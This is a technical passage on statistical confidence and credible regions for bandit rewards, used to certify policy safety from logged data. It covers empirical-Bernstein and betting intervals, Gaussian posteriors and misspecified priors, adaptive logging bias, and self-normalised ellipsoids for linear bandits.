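Empirical-Bernstein intervals use the sample variance but add a term to protect against underestimating it. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, improved the constants in these bounds. In the two-sided form given in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), the half-width for rewards in [0,1] is

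ŝ√(2 log(4/δ′)/n) + 7 log(4/δ′)/(3(n − 1)),

where ŝ is the sample standard deviation. The 4 replaces Hoeffding's 2 because the variance estimate can also fail. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) traces the extra factor to a union bound over the estimates of the mean and the variance.

With the example's counts and δ′ = 0.05/3, the half-widths compare as follows:

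| | Arm 1 (600 rounds) | Arm 2 (300 rounds) | Arm 3 (100 rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.063 | 0.089 | 0.155 |
| Empirical Bernstein, ŝ = 0.5 | 0.089 | 0.138 | 0.295 |
| Empirical Bernstein, ŝ = 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.062 | 0.162 |

When the rewards vary as much as clicks do, estimating the variance makes every interval wider than Hoeffding's. When the standard deviation is only 0.1, the interval for arm 1 is almost half as wide as Hoeffding's, but the interval for arm 3 is still slightly wider. This is because the second term in the formula does not depend on the variance, and with 100 observations it contributes 0.129.

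Waudby-Smith and Ramdas obtain tighter intervals by imagining a series of bets. For each candidate mean m, a bettor starts with one unit of money and bets on each reward in turn, at odds that would be fair if the true mean were m. If m is the true mean, the bettor's expected wealth never exceeds one unit, so by Markov's inequality the final wealth is 1/δ′ or more with probability at most δ′. The confidence set contains every m for which the final wealth is below 1/δ′. Its coverage is valid for any betting rule that uses only past rewards and never risks more money than the bettor has. The interval is tighter when bets against wrong values of m quickly become profitable, and the best bet size depends on the variance seen so far.

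Another method, proposed by Norbert Gaffke in 2005, finds the lower end of the interval by adding an artificial reward of 0 to the n observed rewards and taking a low quantile of their randomly weighted averages. The upper end uses an artificial reward of 1 and a high quantile. Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible*, report that a proof of the method's validity for independent rewards appeared only in 2026. In their simulations, it gave the shortest intervals of the methods compared. For 100 rewards that were 0 or 1 with equal probability, the 95% interval had an average width of 0.202, compared with 0.272 for Hoeffding's. For 1,000 rewards clustered around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.08, the average width was 0.011, compared with 0.086 for Hoeffding's.

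The newest comparison slightly favours betting. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*, choose bets that imitate the most powerful test for Gaussian data. For independent, identically distributed rewards, the width of their interval approaches that of the usual large-sample Gaussian interval, as Gaffke's does. In tests on nine distributions at the 99% level, their standard version was often wider than Gaffke's interval in smaller samples, but generally narrower for the three distributions with low variance. A version that sets its final threshold at random was narrower than Gaffke's at most sample sizes, but an operator making a safety decision may be tempted to draw again if they dislike the result.

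Betting also allows more dependence between rewards. It requires only that each reward have the same mean given all the earlier ones, whereas the proof for Gaffke's interval requires independence. Some betting methods produce a confidence set with gaps, which can't be used as a side of a box. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas prevent gaps by using one variance estimate for all candidate means. With other methods, the operator can fill the gaps, since enlarging a set never reduces its coverage.

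Any of these intervals can replace Hoeffding's in the box if each has failure probability δ/K. If the rewards in the running example are clicks, Gaffke's interval is the same as the Clopper–Pearson interval for a proportion. The half-widths fall from 0.063, 0.089 and 0.155 to about 0.05, 0.07 and 0.12, a reduction of more than a fifth, which is far more than any refinement of the Bonferroni correction could achieve. The ranking of the newer methods is less clear when there are many arms, because the simulations used failure probabilities of 5% and 1% for a single interval, while a box for 1,000 arms with δ = 0.05 requires 0.005% per interval.

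## Regions from Gaussian posteriors

The operator can also build a region, such as a box, from a posterior distribution for the rewards. If the prior and the reward noise are both Gaussian, so is the posterior, and short formulas give the region.

### The update for one arm

Suppose that an arm's mean reward r has the prior N(μ0, σ0²), a Gaussian with mean μ0 and standard deviation σ0, and that each reward comes from N(r, σ²) with σ known. The posterior density is proportional to the prior density times the density of the observed rewards. For n rewards with sample mean r̂, this product is, apart from factors that do not involve r,

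exp(−(r − μ0)²/(2σ0²)) × exp(−n(r − r̂)²/(2σ²)).

The combined exponent is quadratic in r, so the posterior is a Gaussian N(m, s²). Matching the coefficients of r² and r gives

1/s² = 1/σ0² + n/σ² and m = s²(μ0/σ0² + n r̂/σ²).

Precision is the reciprocal of variance. The posterior precision is the sum of the precisions of the prior and the data, and the posterior mean is the average of μ0 and r̂, weighted by those precisions. The prior has the same effect as σ²/σ0² extra observations that average μ0. In the earlier one-arm example, the narrow prior was equivalent to 100 observations, so it outweighed the 25 real ones.

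In the running example, each arm's mean has the prior N(0.5, 0.2²), which carries only as much information as 6.25 observations. The means are independent under this prior, and Slivkins proves that the operator can therefore update each arm separately from its own rewards. For arm 3, the posterior precision is 25 + 400 = 425, so the posterior standard deviation is 1/√425 = 0.0485. The posterior mean is (25 × 0.5 + 400 × 0.4)/425 = 0.406.

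### A box or an ellipsoid

To build a box, the operator takes an interval of z posterior standard deviations on either side of each arm's posterior mean, where z is the value that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds with probability δ/(2K). For K = 3 arms and δ = 0.05, z is 2.39, and the box has a posterior probability of at least 95% by the union bound.

An ellipsoid treats the arms jointly. Divide each arm's deviation from its posterior mean by its posterior standard deviation. Under the posterior, the results are K independent standard Gaussian variables, and the sum of their squares has a χ² distribution with K degrees of freedom. The ellipsoid is therefore the set of reward vectors with

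(r_1 − m_1)²/s_1² + … + (r_K − m_K)²/s_K² ≤ χ²_K(1−δ),

where χ²_K(1−δ) is the value that such a variable stays below with probability 1−δ. For three arms it is 7.81. Its square root is 2.80, so the ellipsoid extends 2.80 standard deviations along each axis.

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 0.500 | 0.598 | 0.406 |
| Posterior standard deviation | 0.0203 | 0.0286 | 0.0485 |
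| Half-width of the box | 0.049 | 0.068 | 0.116 |
| Half-width of the ellipsoid | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.136 |

The credible box is about a quarter narrower than the box from the sub-Gaussian tail bound. The prior accounts for little of the difference, since it reduces the standard deviations by at most 3%. The rest comes from assuming that the noise is exactly Gaussian, which lowers the multiplier from 3.09 to 2.39. Computing a posterior requires an assumption of this kind, because Bayes' rule uses the distribution of the rewards and not just a bound on its tails. The Gaussian assumption is a good approximation for averages of 100 or more clicks at rates near 0.5, but it would be a poor one for 100 clicks at a rate of 1%.

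The ellipsoid leaves out the box's corners, so it has to extend further than the box along each axis to reach 95%. At a corner, all three means are 2.39 standard deviations from their posterior means, which is very unlikely under the posterior. The sum of squares there is 17.2, far above the ellipsoid's limit of 7.81.

Most policies change the probabilities of several arms, so r·w is lowest at a corner of the box, where several rewards are at their limits at once. For the policy (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), with w = (−0.24, 0.33, 0.01), the value of r·w at the posterior means is 0.081. Within the box, r·w can fall by 2.39 times the sum of the terms |w_a|s_a, or 0.035. Within the ellipsoid, it can fall by 2.80 times the square root of the sum of the squares of these terms, or 0.030. The policy is safe for both regions, but the ellipsoid leaves a larger margin.

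With many arms, the comparison depends on how many of them the policy affects. For 1,000 arms, the box extends 4.06 standard deviations along each axis and the ellipsoid extends 32.8. If a policy shifts probability among m arms and the terms |w_a|s_a are equal for all of them, the ellipsoid gives the smaller fall in r·w only when m is at least 66. If the policy moves probability between only two arms, the box gives a much smaller fall.

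The operator may compute both regions from the log and use whichever allows the better policy. With confidence regions, this choice could raise the failure probability. But each credible region has a posterior probability of at least 95% given the log, so either is enough for the safety guarantee. The operator must still fix the prior before looking at the log.

### Arms that share parameters

In a linear bandit, each arm has a known feature vector x and a mean reward xᵀθ, where θ is an unknown vector of d parameters that all the arms share. Suppose that θ has the prior N(μ_θ, Σ_θ) and the noise is N(0, σ²). Let X be the matrix whose rows are the feature vectors of the logged arms, and let R be the vector of logged rewards. The posterior for θ is N(θ̂, Σ̂), with

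Σ̂ = (Σ_θ⁻¹ + XᵀX/σ²)⁻¹ and θ̂ = Σ̂(Σ_θ⁻¹μ_θ + XᵀR/σ²).

These are the one-arm formulas with matrices in place of numbers. The credible region is the ellipsoid

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (θ − θ̂) ≤ χ²_d(1−δ),

whose shape matrix is the posterior precision Σ̂⁻¹. (The appendix by Wan and colleagues prints the reward distribution for separate arms as centred on zero, when it should be centred on r_a, and leaves the shape matrix of this ellipsoid undefined.)

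If every arm has its own parameter, the region is the same as the ellipsoid for separate arms. The model is more useful when arms share features. Suppose the news site in the running example writes a fourth headline whose feature vector is the average of those for headlines 1 and 2. Its mean reward is then the average of theirs. Even with no observations of the new headline, its posterior mean is 0.549 and its posterior standard deviation is 0.0175, which is smaller than the standard deviation for any of the three headlines in the log. There are still three parameters, so the radius of the ellipsoid stays at 2.80. This precision depends on the features being right, because the posterior does not account for any quality of the new headline that the features do not record.

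### Clipping a credible region

Clipping to [0,1] never reduces a confidence interval's coverage, but it can remove much of a credible interval's probability. For the posterior N(0.95, 0.1²), the 95% interval runs from 0.754 to 1.146. Clipping leaves [0.754, 1], which has a Gaussian probability of only about 67%.

The operator knows that the mean can't exceed 1, so the relevant probability is conditional on r lying in [0,1]. For this posterior, the clipped interval has a conditional probability of 0.666/0.691, or about 96%, which is good enough. Clipping doesn't always work this well. For the posterior N(1.1, 0.1²), it leaves [0.904, 1], which has a conditional probability of only about 84%. For N(1.3, 0.1²), the 95% interval lies entirely above 1, so clipping leaves nothing.

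In a Gaussian model, individual rewards can exceed 1 even when the mean reward doesn't, and a few high ones can pull the posterior mean above 1. This can't happen if every reward and the prior mean lie in [0,1]. In the running example, the three posterior means are more than eight standard deviations from 0 and 1, so clipping has no effect.

The fix is to include the limits in the prior, as Slivkins does by defining it on the cube [0,1]^K. With a Gaussian prior, the operator cuts off the part outside the cube and rescales the rest, which has the same effect as conditioning the Gaussian posterior on the cube. The operator then takes quantiles of the conditional distribution. For N(1.1, 0.1²), this gives the interval [0.859, 1], which has exactly 95% probability.

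Exact quantiles are harder to find for an ellipsoid, but the operator can adjust the failure probability instead. Let p be the Gaussian posterior probability of the cube. If the operator builds the ellipsoid with failure probability δp instead of δ and then clips it to the cube, the probability of a miss, conditional on the rewards lying in the cube, is at most δp/p = δ. When rewards are clicks, the operator can also avoid the problem by using a Beta prior, which gives no probability to values outside [0,1]. If the prior is Beta(a, b), the posterior after k clicks in n rounds is Beta(a + k, b + n − k).

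### Where the prior comes from

Wan and colleagues write that a prior can come from domain knowledge or from meta-learning, which means learning from earlier tasks of the same kind. Suppose, for example, that a news site showed 50 past headlines 100 times each, and that their observed click rates averaged 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.206. Part of that spread is sampling noise, which has a standard deviation of about 0.05 for each headline. Subtracting the noise variance gives 0.206² − 0.05² ≈ 0.04, so the true rates vary with a standard deviation of about 0.2. This would justify the prior N(0.5, 0.2²) for a new headline, if new headlines resemble the old ones.

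The estimated prior is itself uncertain. With 50 earlier headlines, the standard error of the estimated spread is roughly 10% of its value, and with five it is about 35%. *Meta-Thompson Sampling* (2021) handles this uncertainty with a meta-prior, a probability distribution over possible priors. For each task, its algorithm draws a prior from this distribution, uses it to choose arms, and updates the distribution with the results. *No Regrets for Learning the Prior in Bandits* (2021) reports experiments in which a related algorithm performed well even with a misspecified meta-prior. *Hierarchical Bayesian Bandits* (Hong, Kveton and colleagues, 2021) extends the analysis to tasks that run in parallel and proves that a more informative prior lowers the bound on regret, the reward lost by not always choosing the best arm.

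These results concern average reward, whereas safety requires a prior that is wide enough. *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (2020), a paper on learning to control physical systems, explicitly assumes that a new task's true parameters lie in the learned prior's credible ellipsoid with probability at least 1−δ. The operator can check this on tasks held back from training and widen the prior if the true parameters fall outside the ellipsoid for too many of them. *Model-Assisted Probabilistic Safe Adaptive Control With Meta-Bayesian Learning* (2023) notes that a large enough prior variance ensures the assumption holds but makes behaviour more cautious. Research on dynamic pricing uses a similar step to allow for error in an estimated covariance matrix, which *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* (2025) calls prior widening.

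In the running example, even an infinitely wide prior would increase the posterior standard deviations by at most 3%, so an operator with this log has little reason to use a narrower one. The prior has the most influence on arms with few observations. For an arm with none, the posterior equals the prior, so the prior N(0.5, 0.05²) would give that arm a 95% interval of 0.402 to 0.598 without any evidence from the log. The safety of a policy that relies on this interval depends on the accuracy of the prior.

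### When the prior is wrong

A narrow, misplaced prior can badly reduce coverage, as in the earlier one-arm example, but a wider prior does much less harm. Suppose arm 3 has the prior N(0.5, 0.2²) and a true mean of 0.9, two prior standard deviations above the centre. With 100 observations, the arm's interval in the credible box still covers the true mean in about 97.4% of datasets, compared with a nominal 98.3%.

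*The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* (2026) calculates how much exploration a learner needs because of a confidently wrong prior. The paper considers a prior that gives probability 1−ε to the wrong arm being best and divides the remaining ε equally among the other K−1 arms. (This ε is separate from the one in the safety constraint.) The data must then overcome log-odds of log((1−ε)(K−1)/ε), which is 3.64 for three arms and ε = 0.05. If the rewards are Gaussian with σ = 0.5 and must distinguish a mean of 0.6 from one of 0.5, each reward contributes 0.02 on average, so about 180 rewards are needed to reach even odds. The paper's example is dosing of the cancer drug 5-FU. Some patients lack DPD, an enzyme that breaks the drug down, so a prior based on the general population is wrong for them.

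A more general result bounds the loss in terms of the total variation distance between two priors, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, study Thompson sampling, which draws a reward vector from the posterior in each round and picks the arm that is best under it. If mean rewards lie in [0,1], using the wrong prior for H rounds changes the total expected reward by at most 2H² times the distance. For a distance of 0.01, the bound is 2 over ten rounds, but over 50 rounds it is 50, the largest total possible, so it guarantees nothing. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the bound can be improved by at most a constant factor for the worst pairs of priors.

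The factor of H² does not apply to a credible region built from a log whose collection did not depend on the operator's prior. The joint distributions of rewards and logs under the true and assumed priors are then exactly as far apart in total variation as the priors, so the region misses the rewards with probability at most δ plus that distance, averaged over the true prior. This bound can also be very loose. If the true prior for arm 3 is N(0.6, 0.2²) and the operator assumes N(0.5, 0.2²), the distance is about 0.20, but the average probability that the arm's interval misses its reward rises only from 1.67% to 1.75%.

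Simulations also suggest that moderate errors in the prior may do little harm. *A Statistically Reliable Optimization Framework for Bandit Experiments in Scientific Discovery* (2026) tuned an experiment for a prior with mean 0.35 and standard deviation 0.15. The design lost little when the true standard deviation was between 0.09 and 0.21, or when the true mean differed moderately from 0.35. But the paper measured this loss by its own objective for experiment design, which does not include the probability of breaking a safety constraint.

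A learner that chooses its own data may have more trouble correcting a wrong prior than a passive one. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) contrasts the persistent effect of a wrong prior on such a learner with passive learning, where the effect usually fades. If the prior understates an arm's reward, the learner may rarely try that arm and so never collect the rewards that would reveal the error.

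The effects of a wrong prior can also persist in models with very many parameters. In *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes*, Neiswanger and Ramdas (2020) simulated an unknown function and estimated it using a Gaussian process (a prior over functions) with deliberately wrong settings. The posterior band was narrow and inaccurate after three observations, and it was still inaccurate after 60.

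Their remedy uses the prior without assuming that it is correct. For each candidate reward vector r, the operator divides the prior density at r by the posterior density. At the true rewards, this ratio starts at 1 and its expected value stays at 1 as data arrive, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The region consists of every r for which the ratio is below 1/δ. It is valid for any prior fixed in advance, provided that the noise model is correct, but it is wider than the credible region, and a poor prior makes it wider still. In the running example, it is an ellipsoid centred on the sample means with a radius of 4.22 standard errors, compared with 2.80 posterior standard deviations for the credible region.

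*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) starts from posterior intervals of β standard deviations and adjusts β according to how often the constraint is violated, widening the intervals when violations become too frequent. The method guarantees a limit on the share of steps that violate the constraint, even if the prior is wrong. Because it adjusts β after violations happen, it suits a long series of decisions in which some failures are acceptable, but it can't protect an operator who must choose one policy using one log.

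### Adaptively logged data

The posterior formulas stay the same even when earlier rewards influenced which arms were chosen later. The probability of the whole log is a product over rounds. Each round contributes the probability of choosing the arm, given the history so far, and the probability of the reward, given the arm and its mean. The first factor does not depend on the unknown means, so it is the same for every candidate r and cancels when Bayes' rule normalizes the posterior.

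When there are contexts, the argument needs two further conditions, which *BFTS* (2026) states in its derivation. The contexts must not depend on the unknown parameters, and the choice of arm may depend only on the history and the current context. A hospital log breaks the second condition if doctors gave a drug to patients who looked frail but did not record the frailty, because their choices then contain information about the outcomes that the model leaves out.

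Slivkins adds that the operator must use the complete log. Suppose an algorithm tries arm 1 in the first round and tries it again in the second only if the first reward was 1. If the log contains only the second round, seeing arm 1 there is evidence that its first reward was 1, but the usual update ignores this. The same problem can arise when someone deletes old records or keeps only the experiments that went well.

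Choosing arms based on past rewards doesn't change the posterior for a given dataset, but it does change how the sample mean is distributed over repeated datasets. Suppose an arm gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the algorithm tries it a second time only if the first reward was 1. The sample mean is 0 half the time, 0.5 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time. It averages 0.375, although the true mean is 0.5. This bias can reduce a credible region's coverage at a fixed reward vector.

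More data do not always remove the influence of the prior. Du, Nair and Janson (2025), in *Bernstein-von Mises for Adaptively Collected Data*, prove that this influence disappears in Gaussian bandits if the number of observations of every arm grows without limit and the prior density is continuous, bounded and positive at the true means. The posterior then approaches a Gaussian centred on the sample means. The convergence may be very slow, because efficient bandit algorithms choose poor arms only about log n times in n rounds. At that rate, increasing the number of rounds from 1,000 to a million only doubles the observations of a poor arm.

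A credible interval can have the wrong coverage even after the prior has lost its influence. The interval for an arm then becomes the standard interval around its sample mean, which can fail if the number of times the algorithm chooses each arm remains unpredictable in large samples. Du and colleagues simulated Thompson sampling with two arms and two batches of 10,000 observations. The 95% credible interval for the difference between the arms' means had the right coverage except when the means were almost equal, where coverage was too high for some differences and too low for others. They warn against assuming that either credible or standard intervals have guaranteed coverage. An operator who needs coverage for every possible reward vector from adaptively logged data needs a region whose coverage proof allows past rewards to influence later choices.

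## Self-normalised ellipsoids for linear bandits

When a bandit algorithm favours arms with good results, the number of times each arm appears in its log depends on the noise in earlier rewards. The confidence intervals derived so far assume that these counts are independent of the rewards, so they can miss the true means more often than their stated error rate. Self-normalised ellipsoids keep their coverage whatever rule the learner uses to choose arms, and they apply to linear bandits, where the arms share parameters.

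### How adaptive logging breaks fixed-sample intervals

Suppose a news site has an old headline with a known mean reward of 0.5 and tests a new one whose true mean is also 0.5. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5. After every reward, the learner computes the usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the sample mean. It stops as soon as the interval excludes 0.5, or after 100 rewards. The final interval misses the true mean about 37% of the time. At any one round chosen in advance, the interval would miss only 5% of the time, but here the learner stops whenever it misses. Without a limit on the number of rewards, the interval would eventually miss with probability 1.

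Adaptive choices also bias the sample means. In the earlier example of an arm that the learner tries again only after a reward of 1, the sample mean was 0.375 on average instead of 0.5. This happens because a first reward of 0 ends the sampling and keeps its full weight, while a first reward of 1 is averaged with a second reward. The opposite rule, trying again only after a 0, gives an average of 0.625. Most bandit algorithms resemble the first rule because they return to arms that did well, so the bias is usually negative. *Statistical Limits of Adaptive Linear Models* (2023) cites *Why adaptively collected data have negative bias and how to correct for it*, by Nie and colleagues, and a paper by Shin and colleagues on the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in bandits.

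A negative bias can make an unsafe policy look safe. If the learner abandoned an arm after unluckily low rewards, the arm's reward estimated from the log is too low, and so is the estimated loss from dropping that arm.

In a linear bandit, the features depend on past noise as well as the counts. Let x_k be the feature vector of the arm chosen in round k and ξ_k the noise in its reward, so that the reward is y_k = x_kᵀθ + ξ_k. After t rounds, define

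G = x_1x_1ᵀ + … + x_tx_tᵀ and h = x_1ξ_1 + … + x_tξ_t.

The error of the ordinary least-squares estimate is G⁻¹h. The vector h has mean zero even with adaptive choices, because each ξ_k is fresh noise when the learner chooses x_k. But adaptive choices make G depend on the same noise as h, so G⁻¹h need not have mean zero or a distribution close to a Gaussian.

### Bounding the noise at every round

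In *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011) bound h relative to a matrix built from G, hence the name "self-normalised". They assume that the noise ξ_k has mean zero and is sub-Gaussian with scale σ, given everything that happened before the reward in round k, including the choice of x_k. The operator doesn't need to know how the learner chose x_k, but the assumption can fail if the choice used information missing from the log, such as the patients' frailty in the hospital example.

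The proof starts with a fixed vector v and the quantity

M(v) = exp(vᵀh/σ − ½vᵀGv).

Before any data arrive, M(v) is 1. Round k multiplies it by exp(vᵀx_kξ_k/σ − ½(vᵀx_k)²). Once the learner has chosen x_k, only ξ_k is random, and the sub-Gaussian condition with s = vᵀx_k/σ shows that this factor's expected value is at most 1. Like the bettor's wealth in the betting intervals, M(v) is therefore a supermartingale, a process whose expected next value never exceeds its current value.

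For a single v fixed in advance, Markov's inequality would bound the noise in one direction. But the noise can push the estimate in any direction, and the v that makes M(v) largest, G⁻¹h/σ, depends on the noise, so choosing it afterwards would invalidate the argument. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues instead average M(v) over a random v, drawn independently of the data from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance I/λ, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number fixed beforehand. An average of supermartingales is a supermartingale, so this average, M̄, also has an expected value of at most 1. This is the method of mixtures, which they trace to work by Robbins and Siegmund in 1970. The ratio of prior to posterior density in the previous section is an average of the same kind.

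The average has a closed form. Write V = G + λI. Multiplying M(v) by the Gaussian density of v gives an exponent of vᵀh/σ − ½vᵀVv, apart from a constant. Completing the square turns this into

‖h‖²_{V⁻¹}/(2σ²) − ½‖v − V⁻¹h/σ‖²_V.

The first term does not involve v. The integral of the exponential of the second is (2π)^{d/2} det(V)^{−½}, where d is the number of parameters, and the Gaussian density contributes a factor of (2π)^{−d/2} det(λI)^{½}. Hence

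M̄ = (det(λI)/det(V))^{½} exp(‖h‖²_{V⁻¹}/(2σ²)).

By Markov's inequality, M̄ reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms, the bound

‖h‖_{V⁻¹} ≤ σ√(2 log(det(V)^{½} det(λI)^{−½}/δ))

holds with probability at least 1−δ.

The argument so far covers only one round chosen in advance. To cover all rounds, let τ be the first round in which the bound fails, and freeze M̄ at its value in that round. A frozen supermartingale is still a supermartingale, so its expected value is at most 1. If the bound ever fails, the frozen value is above 1/δ, and by Markov's inequality this happens with probability at most δ. The general result is Ville's inequality (1939), which *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity* (Martinez-Taboada, Gonzalez and Ramdas, 2026) uses for its bounds.

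An operator who keeps adding rounds to one log can therefore recompute the region every day with the same δ, instead of dividing δ among the days, as long as the true rewards don't change. The learner can also stop collecting data at any time, including the moment that led to the 37% error rate above.

The argument still holds when some rounds are missing from the record, provided that a rule based on earlier rounds decides whether each round counts. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues treat this case. Skipping a round sets its x_k to zero before its noise appears, so the proof is unaffected. The usual Bayesian update, by contrast, needs the complete log. Both methods fail if someone deletes rounds because of the rewards those rounds produced.

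### From the noise bound to an ellipsoid

The centre of the region is the regularised least-squares estimate

θ̂ = V⁻¹(x_1y_1 + … + x_ty_t),

which shrinks the ordinary estimate towards zero. Substituting y_k = x_kᵀθ + ξ_k gives an error with two parts:

θ̂ − θ = V⁻¹h − λV⁻¹θ.

In the V-norm, the first part has length ‖h‖_{V⁻¹}, which the noise bound controls. The second is the bias from shrinkage. Its length is λ‖θ‖_{V⁻¹}, which is at most √λ‖θ‖ because V is at least as large as λI in every direction. If the operator knows a number S with ‖θ‖ ≤ S, the region is the set of all θ satisfying

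‖θ − θ̂‖_V ≤ σ√(2 log(det(V)^{½} det(λI)^{−½}/δ)) + √λ·S.

It contains the true parameters in every round at once with probability at least 1−δ.

The matrix V makes the ellipsoid narrow in directions where the log has many observations and wide where it has few. For an arm with features x, the half-width of the interval for its mean reward is the radius times ‖x‖_{V⁻¹}. The determinant ratio measures how much information the log has added to the starting matrix λI. Its logarithm appears in the radius because the derivation averages over v, since the noise and features aren't known in advance. If no feature vector is longer than 1, the logarithm of the ratio's square root is at most (d/2) log(1 + n/(dλ)) after n rounds. The radius therefore grows roughly as √(d log n), but the ellipsoid still shrinks if V grows faster than the squared radius in every direction.

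The subscript on the norm must be V. The appendix by Wan and colleagues appears to print V⁻¹, which would give the wrong shape. In the running example, with λ = 1 and one parameter per arm, V is diagonal with entries 601, 301 and 101. The correct ellipsoid's half-width along the axis for arm 1 is the radius divided by √601 ≈ 24.5. With V⁻¹, the half-width would be 24.5 times the radius, so the arm with the most data would get the widest interval.

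In *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025) treat rewards as linear in learned features and use the correct form to infer which task a pretrained agent should perform. They also point out the link with Bayesian regression. The ellipsoid has the same centre and shape as the credible region from a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance σ²/λ for each parameter. Only the radius differs, because the credible region relies on the prior and on Gaussian noise.

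Raising λ increases the bias term, while lowering it increases the determinant term and widens the region in directions with little data. In the running example, each mean lies in [0,1], so S = √3. With λ = 1, the radius is 2.4 + 1.7 = 4.1. With λ = 0.03, it is 2.9 + 0.3 = 3.2. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward before fitting halves S, which also reduces the radius to 3.2 with λ = 1. The operator must choose λ and any such shift before looking at the rewards.

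### The price in numbers

Suppose d = 5, σ = λ = S = 1 and δ = 0.05, and the log contains 100 feature vectors of length 1, spread evenly over all directions. Then G = 20I and V = 21I, where I is the identity matrix. The determinant term is 2.5 × log 21 = 7.61, and log(1/δ) is 3.00. The noise part of the radius is √(2 × 10.61) = 4.6, and the bias term adds 1, so the radius is 5.6.

If the features were fixed in advance, the operator would know G before seeing any rewards. The method of mixtures could then draw v from a Gaussian whose covariance is proportional to G⁻¹. The determinant ratio would no longer depend on the number of rounds. A standard closed form for the resulting radius is

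σ√(d + 2√(d log(1/δ)) + 2 log(1/δ)),

which is 4.3 in this example. (Optimising the covariance numerically gives 4.1.) If the noise is also known to be Gaussian, the χ² radius is 3.3.

| | Radius, 100 rounds | Half-width for a unit-length arm, 100 rounds | Radius, 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, fixed features | 3.3 | 0.74 | 3.3 |
| Sub-Gaussian noise, fixed features | 4.3 | 0.97 | 4.3 |
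| Sub-Gaussian noise, adaptive features | 5.6 | 1.22 | 7.6 |

With 100 rounds, allowing for adaptive choices makes the region about 30% wider than the fixed-feature bound, roughly the same effect as discarding two-fifths of the data. With 10,000 rounds, the radius is 76% larger. The region is wider even if the log looks exactly like a fixed design, because the guarantee has to cover the other logs that the learner might have produced.

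Allowing for adaptive choices widens the intervals more when the operator needs them only for a fixed list of arms. With fixed features, a union bound over m arms gives a radius of σ√(2 log(2m/δ)), which does not depend on d. *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (2022) notes that intervals valid for adaptive choices are wider by a factor of √d. With 1,000 arms, 100 parameters, 10,000 evenly spread rounds and the other settings as before, the fixed-feature radius is 4.6 and the adaptive radius is 22.6.

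Even so, the bound was a large improvement when it appeared. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues compare it with a 2008 result by Dani and colleagues, which gives a radius of about 190 in the five-parameter example.

When each arm has its own parameter, the operator can apply the one-dimensional bound to each arm with failure probability δ/K. No S is needed here, because the interval is centred on the plain sample mean. Scaled by σ, the formula of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues gives a half-width of

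σ√((1 + n)/n² × (1 + 2 log(K√(1 + n)/δ)))

for an arm with n observations. If a learner had collected the running example's log adaptively, the intervals would change as follows:

| | Rounds | Half-width, fixed counts | Half-width, adaptive counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 600 | 0.063 | 0.081 |
| Arm 2 | 300 | 0.089 | 0.112 |
| Arm 3 | 100 | 0.155 | 0.187 |

For the policy (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), the value of r·w at the sample means is 0.082. Errors within the fixed-count box can lower it by 0.046, and errors within the adaptive box by 0.058. The policy passes the safety test with either box, but by a smaller margin with the adaptive box.

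Some of the extra width is avoidable. The 1 added to the logarithm comes from a loose estimate of the determinant, which in one dimension is exactly 1 + n. Removing the 1 reduces arm 3's half-width to 0.18. An operator who expects about 100 observations of arm 3 can also set λ = 9 instead of 1, which reduces the half-width to 0.17. The resulting interval is only 10% wider than the fixed-count interval, even though it holds for every count.

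A simpler way to allow for adaptive counts is a union bound over every count an arm might have reached. This gives arm 3 a half-width of 0.24 after 1,000 rounds. If the learner then played other arms for a million rounds, the union bound would widen the interval to about 0.31, even though there would be no new data on arm 3. The self-normalised interval would not change, because it depends only on the arm's own count.

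### Whether the price can be avoided

Lattimore, in *A Lower Bound for Linear and Kernel Regression with Adaptive Covariates*, proves that the continuous-time version of the 2011 bound cannot be improved in general. A learner that chooses features in response to the noise can thus cause errors that are impossible with a fixed design. His experiments suggest that the bound cannot be improved in general for ordinary, discrete rounds either.

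The regularisation is also necessary. In *Self-Normalized Martingales and Uniform Regret Bounds for Linear Regression*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) study the case where λ = 0 and the noise in each round is a random sign, +1 or −1. With two or more parameters, they construct adaptive features for which the expected value of ‖h‖²_{G⁻¹} is almost as large as the number of rounds (using a pseudoinverse when G has no inverse). The sum of the squared noise equals the number of rounds, so a regression with two parameters can fit pure noise almost perfectly, however many rounds there are.

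In their construction, each new feature vector is perpendicular, in a suitably scaled geometry, to the current fitted error. The noise then adds a constant amount to the squared norm, whatever its sign. With only one parameter, there is no perpendicular direction, and Chen and colleagues prove that in this case the expected squared norm is at most 4 log T + 2 after T rounds.

This result does not undermine the usual ellipsoid, because the construction needs feature vectors of vastly different lengths. For the regression to explain 90% of the noise, each round must multiply the determinant by 10, so after 100 rounds the longest vector is more than 20 orders of magnitude longer than the shortest. If all the vectors have length 1, the determinant must grow far more slowly. The result still shows why a bound needs some reference scale, which λ supplies.

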